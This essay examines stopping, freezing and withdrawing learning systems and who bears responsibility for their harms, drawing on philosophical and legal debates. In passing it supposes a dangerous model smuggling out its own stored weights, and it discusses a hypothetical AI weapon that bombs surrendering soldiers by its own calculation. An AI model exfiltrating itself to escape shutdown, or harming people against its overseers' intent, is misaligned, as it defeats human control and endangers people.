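# Stopping and freezing learning systems, and who answers for the harm they do

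## What it means to stop or freeze a learning system, and what it means to be responsible

A learning system is a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience instead of from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, driver-assistance software, programs that read medical scans, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who build or run such a system can control it by freezing or stopping it. Freezing means ending its learning while continuing to use it. Stopping covers everything from taking away one permission to shutting the whole system down. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much these controls achieve, and about whether having such a control makes a person responsible for the harm the system does.

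### Training and use

A program might estimate taxi fares by multiplying the length of a trip by a number. The number starts at 2, so the program predicts a fare of 20 for a 10 km trip. A training procedure compares this prediction with the 30 the passenger actually paid, raises the number slightly, and moves on to the next recorded trip. After enough trips, the number settles near the value that gives the smallest errors.

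That number is a weight. Each training step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* measures the error on the example, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which that error grows as the weight grows, and η is a small step size. If *E* is the squared error, the derivative for the taxi trip is −200, so a step size of 0.001 moves the weight from 2 to 2.2.

Large systems do the same thing with a vast number of weights at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes networks built from layers of simple processing units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. Developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with narrower data and with rewards and penalties for its outputs. No engineer chooses the individual weights, and researchers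 still have a poor understanding of what happens inside the finished network.

Using the network is a different process, which engineers call inference. Someone types a question, and the computer runs it through the network with its current weights to produce an answer. Earlier parts of a conversation can shape later answers because the software feeds them back in as input, but this doesn't change the weights. A chatbot of this kind is therefore frozen between updates.

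Some systems keep learning while in use, which is called continual learning. In a discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms, which stay as they were when the agency cleared them, from adaptive ones, which may later give a different output for the same input. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that the FDA has since issued final guidance on a middle option, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it may make to a device already on the market.

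Developers can freeze a model's weights and still change the filters, databases and web access around it. Even more can change in AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as browsers, code or accounts, with little human involvement. An agent with fixed weights may still keep a memory of past tasks and act on it later. Changes in the world can also make a frozen system wrong, a problem engineers call drift. If the city raises its taxi fares, for example, the frozen fare program becomes inaccurate.

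### The controls and who holds them

The three parties closest to a system are the developer that builds it, the deployer that puts it to use, and the operator who runs or watches it. Many deployers rent computing from a cloud provider, which may also offer the developer's model to its own customers. The table shows the usual division of powers, though contracts and technical set-ups vary a good deal.

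| Control | What it ends | Way back | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Changes to a model still in training; earlier versions may stay in use | Resume from the last saved copy | Developer |
| Freeze | Learning; use goes on | Start training again | Developer, or a deployer that trains its own copy |
| Cutting permissions or tools | Particular actions, such as sending mail or running code | Restore the permission | Operator, deployer, or the owner of the account or service behind the tool |
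| Suspension | All operation, for a time | Restart | Operator or deployer for its own installation; developer or cloud provider for a model it hosts |
| Withdrawal | Use by everyone, or by a class of users | Release the model again, if someone kept the weights | Developer; cloud provider for its own customers |
| Storage of the weights | Nothing by itself; it usually follows withdrawal | Load the stored weights | Developer |
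| Deletion of the weights | All further use, if no other copy exists | None, short of training a new model | Developer, and anyone else for the copies they hold |

A public authority can seldom stop a system directly, so it orders one of the other parties to act. "Way back" has a narrow meaning here, since an operator can restart an agent but cannot unsend the messages it sent. Stopping a system can also cause harm. For example, cutting the power to a car at speed does not bring it to a safe state, which is a condition it can remain in without causing harm.

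In June 2026 several of these parties had to act on the same two models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

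The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own services, while access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to be restored separately. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, but Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, independently reported both the export controls and the return. The stop was far wider than the order because the only control Anthropic could use immediately was a blunt one. Anthropic says its remedy was to train a new classifier, a smaller system outside the model, to screen requests and block the technique the Amazon researchers had found.

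Withdrawal can also be partial, so a model that a company calls "retired" may still be in use. Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, on January 5, 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the model remains available to all paying users of the company's chat service and, on request, to programmers.

Whether a model's withdrawal is final depends on what happens to its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic undertakes to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that this could be reckless in the case where a shutdown matters most. If a company shuts down a model because it has proved severely dangerous, an outsider might steal the stored weights,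 or the model or a related one might smuggle them out. The objection looks right for that case, but it does not count against the commitment in the ordinary case, where a developer retires a model because serving it costs too much.

Authorities have occasionally ordered companies to delete their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, included "any models or algorithms" in the definitions of its order against Everalbum, the company behind the Ever app. The JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal explains that Everalbum had obtained its users' data by deception and had to delete what it had built with that data. Earlier settlements had fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let both keep their models. The FTC based the Everalbum order on how the company got its data, so the case establishes that an authority can order a model's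 weights deleted, but not that it would do so because the model was unsafe.

All of this assumes that someone still controls the copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can shut down its own service but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot recall the model.

### Four senses of responsibility

Calling a person responsible for a harm can mean at least four things, and disputes about AI often shift between these meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them, drawing on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its worked example is an imagined fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed vessel. A person at a station on shore normally controls the crewless ship, but it is steering itself when the accident happens.

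One question is who or what caused the collision. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Many things can pass this test, including a misclassified obstacle, a design decision made years before, and a failure to take over the controls, since omissions also count. Causing a harm in this sense does not by itself imply blame.

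Who had a duty to act beforehand is a separate question. Duties come with roles. The person on shore may have the task of watching the ship, and the manufacturer may have a legal duty to test it. Porter and colleagues add that nobody should be given a duty that they cannot practically carry out or that conflicts with their other duties.

Responsibility can also mean owing compensation. In negligence, the main basis for accident claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Other rules require less. Under strict liability, which applies to some product liability claims, a party must pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of an employee,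 so that, as *What's my role?* (2024) observes, one can answer for a harm without having contributed to it.

The last kind of responsibility is blame. A person may have helped to cause the collision, and may have to pay for it, without deserving anyone's resentment. Porter and colleagues argue that the ship itself can be neither blamed nor held liable. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and on their account it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Any such responsibility must therefore fall on people or institutions.

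These senses of responsibility are linked, but none determines the others. According to Porter and colleagues, causing a harm and failing in a duty are each necessary for deserving blame, but neither is enough on its own.

To "answer for" something can mean having to explain oneself or being liable to blame, a distinction Duff (2009) draws in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*. If a driver damages a parked car, its owner may fairly demand an explanation before knowing whether anyone was at fault, and a good explanation (the driver swerved to miss a child) ends the matter without blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly distinguishes culpability from the duty to give one's reasons. So someone who agrees that the holder of a switch must "answer for" a harm may have conceded that the holder is liable to blame, or only that the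 holder owes an explanation of what happened.

### Control and knowledge

Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the two classic conditions for blame back at least to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what they did, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might result.

Duff gives the example of a guest who walks down a friend's hall and knocks over a valuable vase. Ordinarily the friend may blame the guest. But suppose the guest stumbled into the vase because a child rushed down the hall, so the guest had no control over what happened. Or suppose someone had just put the vase behind a door, and the guest opened the door without knowing, or having any reason to expect, that anything was there. In both cases the guest helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it.

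Ignorance does not always excuse a person who causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of a man in a fitness centre who presses a button he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks a woman's arm. If he had ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and does not fully excuse him. Lack of control does not always excuse a person either. Duff's driver cannot avoid the crash once the steering fails, but the car's owner may still blame the driver for not having had the steering checked. The fault can therefore lie at an earlier moment, when the person could have looked, asked or prepared.

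Philosophers also disagree about how precise the knowledge must be. Some hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if they believed that exactly that kind of harm might follow, while others think it is enough that they believed somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for a developer who expects a system to fail now and then but cannot tell how, when or for whom.

### The question of the unused switch

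People readily blame one another for failing to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of someone who comes upon a car accident, has a mobile phone and does not call for help. Failing to stop or freeze a learning system looks similar. An operator might see a system behaving oddly and leave it running, or a developer might have grounds to freeze a model but let it keep learning, and someone is harmed. Is a person responsible for that harm if they could have stopped or frozen the system and did not?

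There are four views on who answers for the harm a learning system does. On the gap view, some harms leave a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should answer but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Being able to stop the system does not close this gap. On the control view, whoever could have stopped or frozen the system answers for the harm. On the misplaced-blame view, a stop control tends to put the blame on a person who had little real chance to use it. On the no-fault view, the law should settle who pays for the harm without asking who could have stopped the system.

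## The view that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does

Philosophers still discuss the gap view in the form Andreas Matthias gave it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that a society that uses learning machines must either give them up, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

### From the operating manual to the learning machine

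Matthias begins with control and knowledge, the classic conditions for responsibility, and treats knowledge as part of control. For ordinary machines, he thinks, who has control depends on the operating manual. The manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who has read it can predict the machine and use it as they choose. The manufacturer thus transfers control to the operator through the manual, and the operator accepts responsibility by putting the machine to work. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

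The manual need not be written. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

Sometimes neither party is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society pays for the loss, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

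He then changes the example so that the vehicle learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, that the code was correct, and that the decision rested partly on records the vehicle made after it reached Mars.

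The argument behind the example runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what led to it.
2. Having control over a machine means being able to predict what it will do in normal use and to act on that prediction.
3. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
4. So neither of them has enough control over some of the harm it does, and nobody else has either.

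Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible for that harm. He claims only that there is a growing class of actions for which the people usually held responsible are not responsible, not that learning machines are always out of control.

Matthias's other main example is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building. One morning it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but nobody could have used that proof to predict what the lifts would do that morning. Matthias also says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not settle who is responsible when one of them fails.

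### What the programmer loses

Matthias argues that programmers lose control by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network has only weights, which nobody can read as rules, so the programmer has to test it from outside. If the network also keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. Some programs write other programs, which puts another layer between the programmer and the result. When a software agent works far from its maker, the maker may not hear of a fault until it is too late to step in.

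Freezing would solve only part of this. It keeps the tests from going out of date through further learning, but the weights remain as hard to read as before, and how far testing can make up for that is an empirical question. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, which its designers built to raise false alarms rather than miss a cancer. A healthy patient may therefore receive a frightening diagnosis. This could happen even if the program did not keep learning in the clinic, yet Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarm, because the program's limits were known and the designers had moved the errors to where they do less damage.

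### Why the lifts keep learning

Matthias's discussion of reinforcement learning matters most for freezing. In this method, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, which he says removes the line between training and use. In his example, a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts hosts a week-long conference on floor 34. The lift system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting at that floor, and should change again when the conference ends. He thinks only a system that learns in the building can do this. Since it learns by trial and error, errors are unavoidable, and its creator has to "explicitly permit" them.

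But in this passage Matthias claims only that the lifts cannot work *optimally* unless they keep learning, which does not show that freezing them is impossible. Frozen lifts would still carry passengers, though during the conference they might wait at the wrong floors, which would annoy people on floor 34. By the end of the paper, Matthias makes the much stronger claim that "practically useful technologies will have to learn during operation", which does not follow.

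A building may also lose less by freezing its lift controller than he assumed. Crites and Barto (1998), in *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already reported that, in simulation, learning controllers beat the best rule-based methods they knew of. Simulation is also a practical way to train. *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) puts the training time for early learning controllers at about 60,000 hours, which would be nearly seven years of lifts running day and night. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, modelled a real building with six lifts and fifteen floors and trained a controller that outperformed a traditional rule-based one. So reinforcement learning does not have to happen while the lifts carry passengers. But beating fixed rules is easier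 than matching a system that never stops learning, so these results leave open how much a building would lose by freezing its controller.

A frozen controller can handle some conferences. If its inputs include the number of recent calls from each floor and its training included similar surges, the same weights can send lifts to floor 34 when calls from there increase. For demand unlike anything in its training, the manufacturer could retrain the controller, test it and freeze it again, but the change would come a few days late.

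Makers of medical software have often accepted this kind of drawback. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* reports that most of the AI health tools the FDA had approved were locked. It adds that locked tools are not inherently safer, because they are exposed to drift. Continued learning has another drawback that Matthias does not discuss. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that a medical system that keeps learning can differ from earlier versions of itself and from other copies in use at the same time. Two hospitals could therefore get different answers from the same product.

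### Is it a choice not to freeze?

If the lifts could run with their learning frozen, somebody decided to let them go on learning. Matthias comes close to this point in a footnote, where he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without properly warning of their dangers. He sets this aside as a different matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell, though for lifts there probably was one.

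Matthias's reasons for thinking that we cannot give up learning machines have the same weakness. He argues that planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for "simpler, statically programmed machines", and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He may well be right. But when he presents his two options, he does not consider another way out, which is to use a network that engineers train and then freeze. Such a network is neither a simple hand-written program nor a machine that rewrites itself in use.

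Whoever keeps the learning switched on accepts some errors in return for shorter waits, and can fairly be asked to explain that decision. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether the decision was reasonable. If the lifts save thousands of people a little time every day and strand someone once a year, the decision was probably reasonable, and nobody is to blame when the stranded person misses a meeting. It would be much harder to defend if the errors could injure passengers.

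Matthias could reply that accepting some errors is not the same as controlling this one. I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves him with a smaller responsibility gap.

If it was reasonable to let the machine keep learning, the harm resembles the loss of the radio-controlled vehicle in the sandstorm, an accident that was nobody's fault. Matthias himself says society already has ways of dealing with such accidents.

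He is more convincing about stopping a machine than about freezing one. A supervisor cannot correct a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly, such as the controller of a nuclear power plant. Putting an expert beside every cancer-detecting program does not help either, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A working stop button would not let the Mars technician keep the vehicle out of the hole, because a picture of the hole takes 20 minutes to reach Earth and the command takes another 20 to get back, and by then the vehicle has already fallen in.

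### A weapon that picks its own targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) finds a similar gap in a hypothetical military case. An aircraft directed by an AI system bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned but has bombed them for reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

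Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. If they warned the military that the system might attack the wrong targets, the military took on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts holding commanding officers responsible for what existing weapons do, as we already do when artillery shells land off target. He thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. In his view, holding the machine responsible would make sense only if we could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to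 control them but are not mature enough to be responsible for themselves.

Sparrow adds that fighting a war justly requires someone who can take responsibility for the deaths, because to kill people without such a person is to treat them like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias thinks society has to live with the responsibility gap and manage it, whereas Sparrow sees it as a reason not to deploy the machine at all.

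Freezing a weapon's learning would not resolve Sparrow's concern, which is that the weapon chooses its own targets. It could still do so if its learning had ended at the factory. He says that if the weapon were only hard to predict, it might be close enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. Sparrow agrees that a human veto over every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armed forces to abandon it. Air combat may soon leave less time than a person needs to decide, an enemy can attack the radio link, and a side that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

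Sparrow's argument depends on a strong idea of machine autonomy, which he admits he cannot fully explain. He calls the sense in which the weapon "could" attack a different target somewhat mysterious. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) denies that AI systems are agents and maintains that the commander keeps control, because the commander had a choice whether to activate the weapon. Sparrow could answer that choosing to launch a weapon is not choosing to bomb surrendering soldiers. Defenders of the control view have to show that the choice to launch is enough for blame.

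### Responsibility without control

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree with Matthias that nobody can fully predict a learning robot, and give more precise reasons. They begin with a mathematical theory called probably approximately correct learning. For some tasks, the theory guarantees that a learner with enough random examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. The engineer can make δ and ε as small as they like, but smaller values require more examples and computing.

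Such a guarantee is not available for every task, and it limits only how often the robot goes wrong. With ε at 0.001, a household robot may make one mistake in a thousand actions, and that mistake might be dropping a cup or scalding a child. In practice, engineers usually rely on tests with fresh examples instead, and good results can mislead them if the examples do not represent what the robot will encounter in people's homes. These shortcomings apply to a robot that has finished its training, so freezing it does not remove them.

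Marino and Tamburrini nevertheless reject the gap. They argue that Matthias stretches the control condition too far. It may hold for moral blame, but employers and producers have long been legally liable for damage they did not control, on the principle that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. For learning robots, society must therefore decide which risks to tolerate and how to share out compensation. Marino and Tamburrini think computer scientists should help assess the risks, but they want wider groups to take part in setting the rules.

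This is a good reply to part of Matthias's argument. He says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, but control is far less plausible as a condition for having to pay than as a condition for deserving blame. Marino and Tamburrini do not narrow the moral gap, however. A family that receives compensation may still want to know whether anybody did wrong. Their example of parents who answer for damage by their children after failing to educate or supervise them properly is also less helpful than it seems, because those parents are at fault.

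### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this dispute concerns only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap. The first two columns of the table follow their division, and the third is an inference from it.

| Gap | What is missing | What a stop or a freeze could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A stop gives someone the power to prevent harm, but not the knowledge of when to act. A freeze takes away the excuse that the system learned something new after release. |
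| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI | A stop does not help. A freeze lets investigators rerun the same system on the same data, but its weights stay hard to read. |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens, for instance because a contractor runs the software | Very little. An agency can suspend a system and still be unable to explain what it did. |
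| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to carry it out | Giving a particular person the duty to stop the system can help, if that person has the training and authority to do it. |

A stop control is therefore relevant mainly to culpability and active responsibility, and even there it provides only part of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask for. They want organisations to make sure that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do and is able to fulfil their own role in it. A person who can stop the system but lacks this understanding would not meet the standard.

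They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gap as new and intractable. They point out that large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harm through many small contributions, none of which seems to deserve much blame. They also disagree with Sparrow about the officer. A commander with enough knowledge and training who deliberately deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road. On this view, the fault lies in deciding to deploy the system, much as it may lie in deciding to leave the lifts learning.

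Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise people who see no problem at all. They discuss Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that we accept this. They reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair, because nobody can say that a manufacturer met a standard until someone has set it. It also applies to the judgement that leaving the lifts to learn was a reasonable trade-off.

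### The gap view and AI agents

Recent papers apply the gap view to AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does on its own, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. This is a weaker claim than Matthias's. Blame does not require complete control, which even drivers lack over their cars, and several people may share the blame when it is hard to single out one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the danger more carefully, as responsibility becoming so diffuse that it loses its effect.

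The Mars vehicle is the closest of Matthias's examples to these agents. It learned by adding pictures and estimates to a memory, so it could keep learning with its weights fixed, as an agent that remembers past tasks can. To freeze such a system completely, its operator would also have to stop it from adding to its memory, which would make the memory less useful.

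## The view that whoever can stop or freeze the system answers for it

Defenders of the control view look at what people decided about a learning machine, such as whether to let it keep learning and whether to leave it running once something looked wrong. Matthias asks instead who could have predicted what the machine would do.

A hypothetical robot carries bins through a warehouse where people also work. Its maker delivered it with learning switched on, so it adjusts its speed and routes to bring bins to the packing benches sooner. The maker can freeze its learning remotely, the site manager can suspend it from the office, and anyone nearby can halt it with a button on the wall. In its third week, the robot learns to save time by cutting close round the end of a bench. On Monday, two workers tell the manager that it nearly hit them. On Wednesday, it comes round the bench and breaks a packer's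 ankle while a colleague stands next to the button.

The freezing argument is mainly about the maker:

1. Somebody decides to release a system as good enough, or to let it go on learning after release.
2. They can make that decision carefully or carelessly, depending on what they found out about the risks and what they did to limit them.
3. If they make it carelessly, they are to blame for the kind of harm that made it careless, even if they could not predict the particular accident.

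The stopping argument is mainly about the manager and the colleague:

1. Someone who can end a danger, and ought to, is responsible for the harm that follows if they let it continue.
2. A person with a working stop control can end the danger that a machine poses.
3. So if they ought to use the control and leave the machine running, they are responsible for the harm that follows.

Freezing can be the wrong choice even if the freezing argument is right, because releasing a frozen robot that nobody tested around people can also be careless. The argument also doesn't require anyone to have foreseen Wednesday's accident, because the fault would lie in a decision made weeks earlier. The stopping argument depends much more on what each person saw and when, and on the words "and ought to".

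### Who can start, take over or stop the machine

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) compares two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted it bore some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

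Nyholm grants that such a car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and keeps to traffic rules. But people choose its goals, supervise it, and can take over, stop it or update it, so he treats the driving as a collaboration in which humans are in charge. He compares it to a bank robbery that an adult plans and supervises while a child with a gun carries out most of it. We would hold the adult responsible, and he thinks a person who supervises a car and would take over if necessary is likewise responsible for how it drives. If the maker monitors the car and keeps updating it, the maker's engineers are mainly responsible.

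The robbery is an imperfect comparison, because the adult wants the bank robbed and nobody wanted the Tesla to hit the truck. It shows that someone can be responsible without doing the work themselves, but blame for an accident requires something more, such as carelessness. Another of Nyholm's examples fits accidents better. Someone who chooses to use a device they know is dangerous, and which runs on a randomising algorithm, cannot excuse the harm by saying they could not predict it. This answers Matthias well wherever people knew that a machine might do something dangerous.

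Nyholm treats the ability to stop a machine as one consideration among several. He also considers who supervises it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, who understands at least roughly how it works, who owns it, and what roles people have. These considerations can point to different people. When someone travels in a car they own, they choose the destination while the company determines how the car gets there, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. In the warehouse, the maker understands the robot best and the manager hears the complaints, while the colleague can stop it most quickly but probably knows the least about it.

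Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can update or at least turn off. He accepts that there could be a genuine responsibility gap if people completely lost control of a machine.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further and deny that responsibility gaps can exist. They made this case in a 2023 article and again in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024). They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign, so the idea of a gap is contradictory.

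The argument works against that definition, but other definitions avoid the contradiction. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, use one from Johannes Himmelreich. On his definition, there is a gap when a system that can act but cannot be responsible does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, though a human who did the same would be. The definition does not include the claim that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the system is better compared with a young child than with an adult, and that we don't think anything has gone wrong when a young child escapes blame. That is true, but we usually ask what the parents were doing.

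Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account of how people overlook blame is more useful than the argument about definitions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but could have decided earlier not to drive. With machines, the earlier mistake may be someone else's. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who take part directly in what happens, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible. In one of their examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame, but the people running the plant day to day have an excuse, because the safeguards were not their job.

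Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps. A system has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such a system exposes other people to more risk than is morally acceptable. The warehouse robot had a control gap before it hurt anyone, perhaps from the day its maker let it keep less distance from people in order to move faster. Whoever designs, makes or regulates such a system has a duty to close the gap. They can improve the system, give its operators the means and understanding to intervene, surround it with safety barriers, or restrict where it may work. A fence between the robot and the packers might have been enough to close the gap in the warehouse.

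This improves on the freezing argument because the maker's duty is to keep the risk acceptable, and freezing is only one way to do that. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not say how much risk is acceptable, except that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) bases responsibility on the decision to delegate a task to a machine. Those who made that decision remain responsible for what the machine does, even if they later lose control of it or do not know what it is doing. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses lifting robots that adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A robot wrenches one resident's shoulders and wrists because he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. Arguably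 nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this.

Porter's standard for blame is stricter than negligence, because people can also be to blame if their purpose in using the machine did not justify the risk. The care home has a strong justification, since the robots help its residents and spare its staff exhausting work. Getting bins to a bench slightly sooner is a weaker reason for letting a robot experiment around people.

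### Whether any gap remains

Munch and colleagues see a problem with tracing all blame to an earlier decision. If choosing to use a machine made someone fully responsible for everything it later did, responsibility gaps would be impossible, and it would be puzzling that so many philosophers believe in them. Munch and colleagues give the example of a government that lets an AI system decide who receives financial aid. They find it plausible that the government is at least partly responsible for the system's decisions. But partial responsibility for using the system does not imply full blame for each person it wrongly turns down.

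Peter Königs takes a position between that of Matthias and that of Hindriks and Veluwenkamp. *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) quotes him as accepting that gaps may arise, but only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Anyone whose negligence or recklessness led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so Königs thinks we need not worry much about the gaps. If the warehouse robot's maker had tested it thoroughly and the manager had acted on every complaint, an injury might still be nobody's fault, but careless makers and managers would still have reason to fear blame.

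Champagne objects that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection relies too much on the meaning of a word. Even if every gap is bad in some respect, it may still be a small problem, depending on how often careful people cause serious harm with learning machines.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible process that can adapt to new machines. *Find the Gap* quotes him as saying that, when we hold others to account, often "we want to see that the future is better than the past". On this view, the packer could demand that the maker explain the accident and change the robot, without first proving that anyone controlled its route. The view is less convincing as a case for punishment, because the usual conditions of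 knowledge and control still apply there, as *Owning Decisions* points out. The manager could fairly object to losing a job over a danger that nobody could have noticed, even if firing managers made other warehouses safer.

### Five conditions for blaming someone who did not stop a system

The stopping argument applies only to people who ought to have stopped the system. To blame someone for not doing so, five conditions should hold:

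1. They could stop it, which means that the control worked and they were able and allowed to use it.
2. They knew about the danger or should have known about it.
3. They had time to recognise the danger and act.
4. Stopping the system would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost.
5. It was their duty to stop it.

The first four conditions apply the usual requirements of control and knowledge to stopping a system. The fifth depends largely on a person's role. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that developers of autonomous systems must think especially carefully about possible harm, because they often cannot predict exactly what the system will decide.

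The warehouse manager meets all five conditions and is therefore to blame. The office control worked, the two complaints were clear, and the manager had two days to act. Suspending the robot would have made some deliveries late but prevented the injury, and keeping the site safe was part of the manager's job. The maker may also be to blame if it never tested what the robot could learn to do near people. Changing any one of the conditions would change these judgments.

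**Ability.** Suppose the manager tried to suspend the robot on Monday and the command failed. The manager is then not to blame for leaving it running, but is perhaps to blame for failing to close the aisle or tell someone to press the red button. Much of the blame moves to whoever should have kept the command working. If the site had never had a way to suspend the robot, the fault might lie with whoever should have provided one. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of AI incidents, similarly separates cases in which nobody used an available stop from cases in which a stop could have been provided but wasn't.

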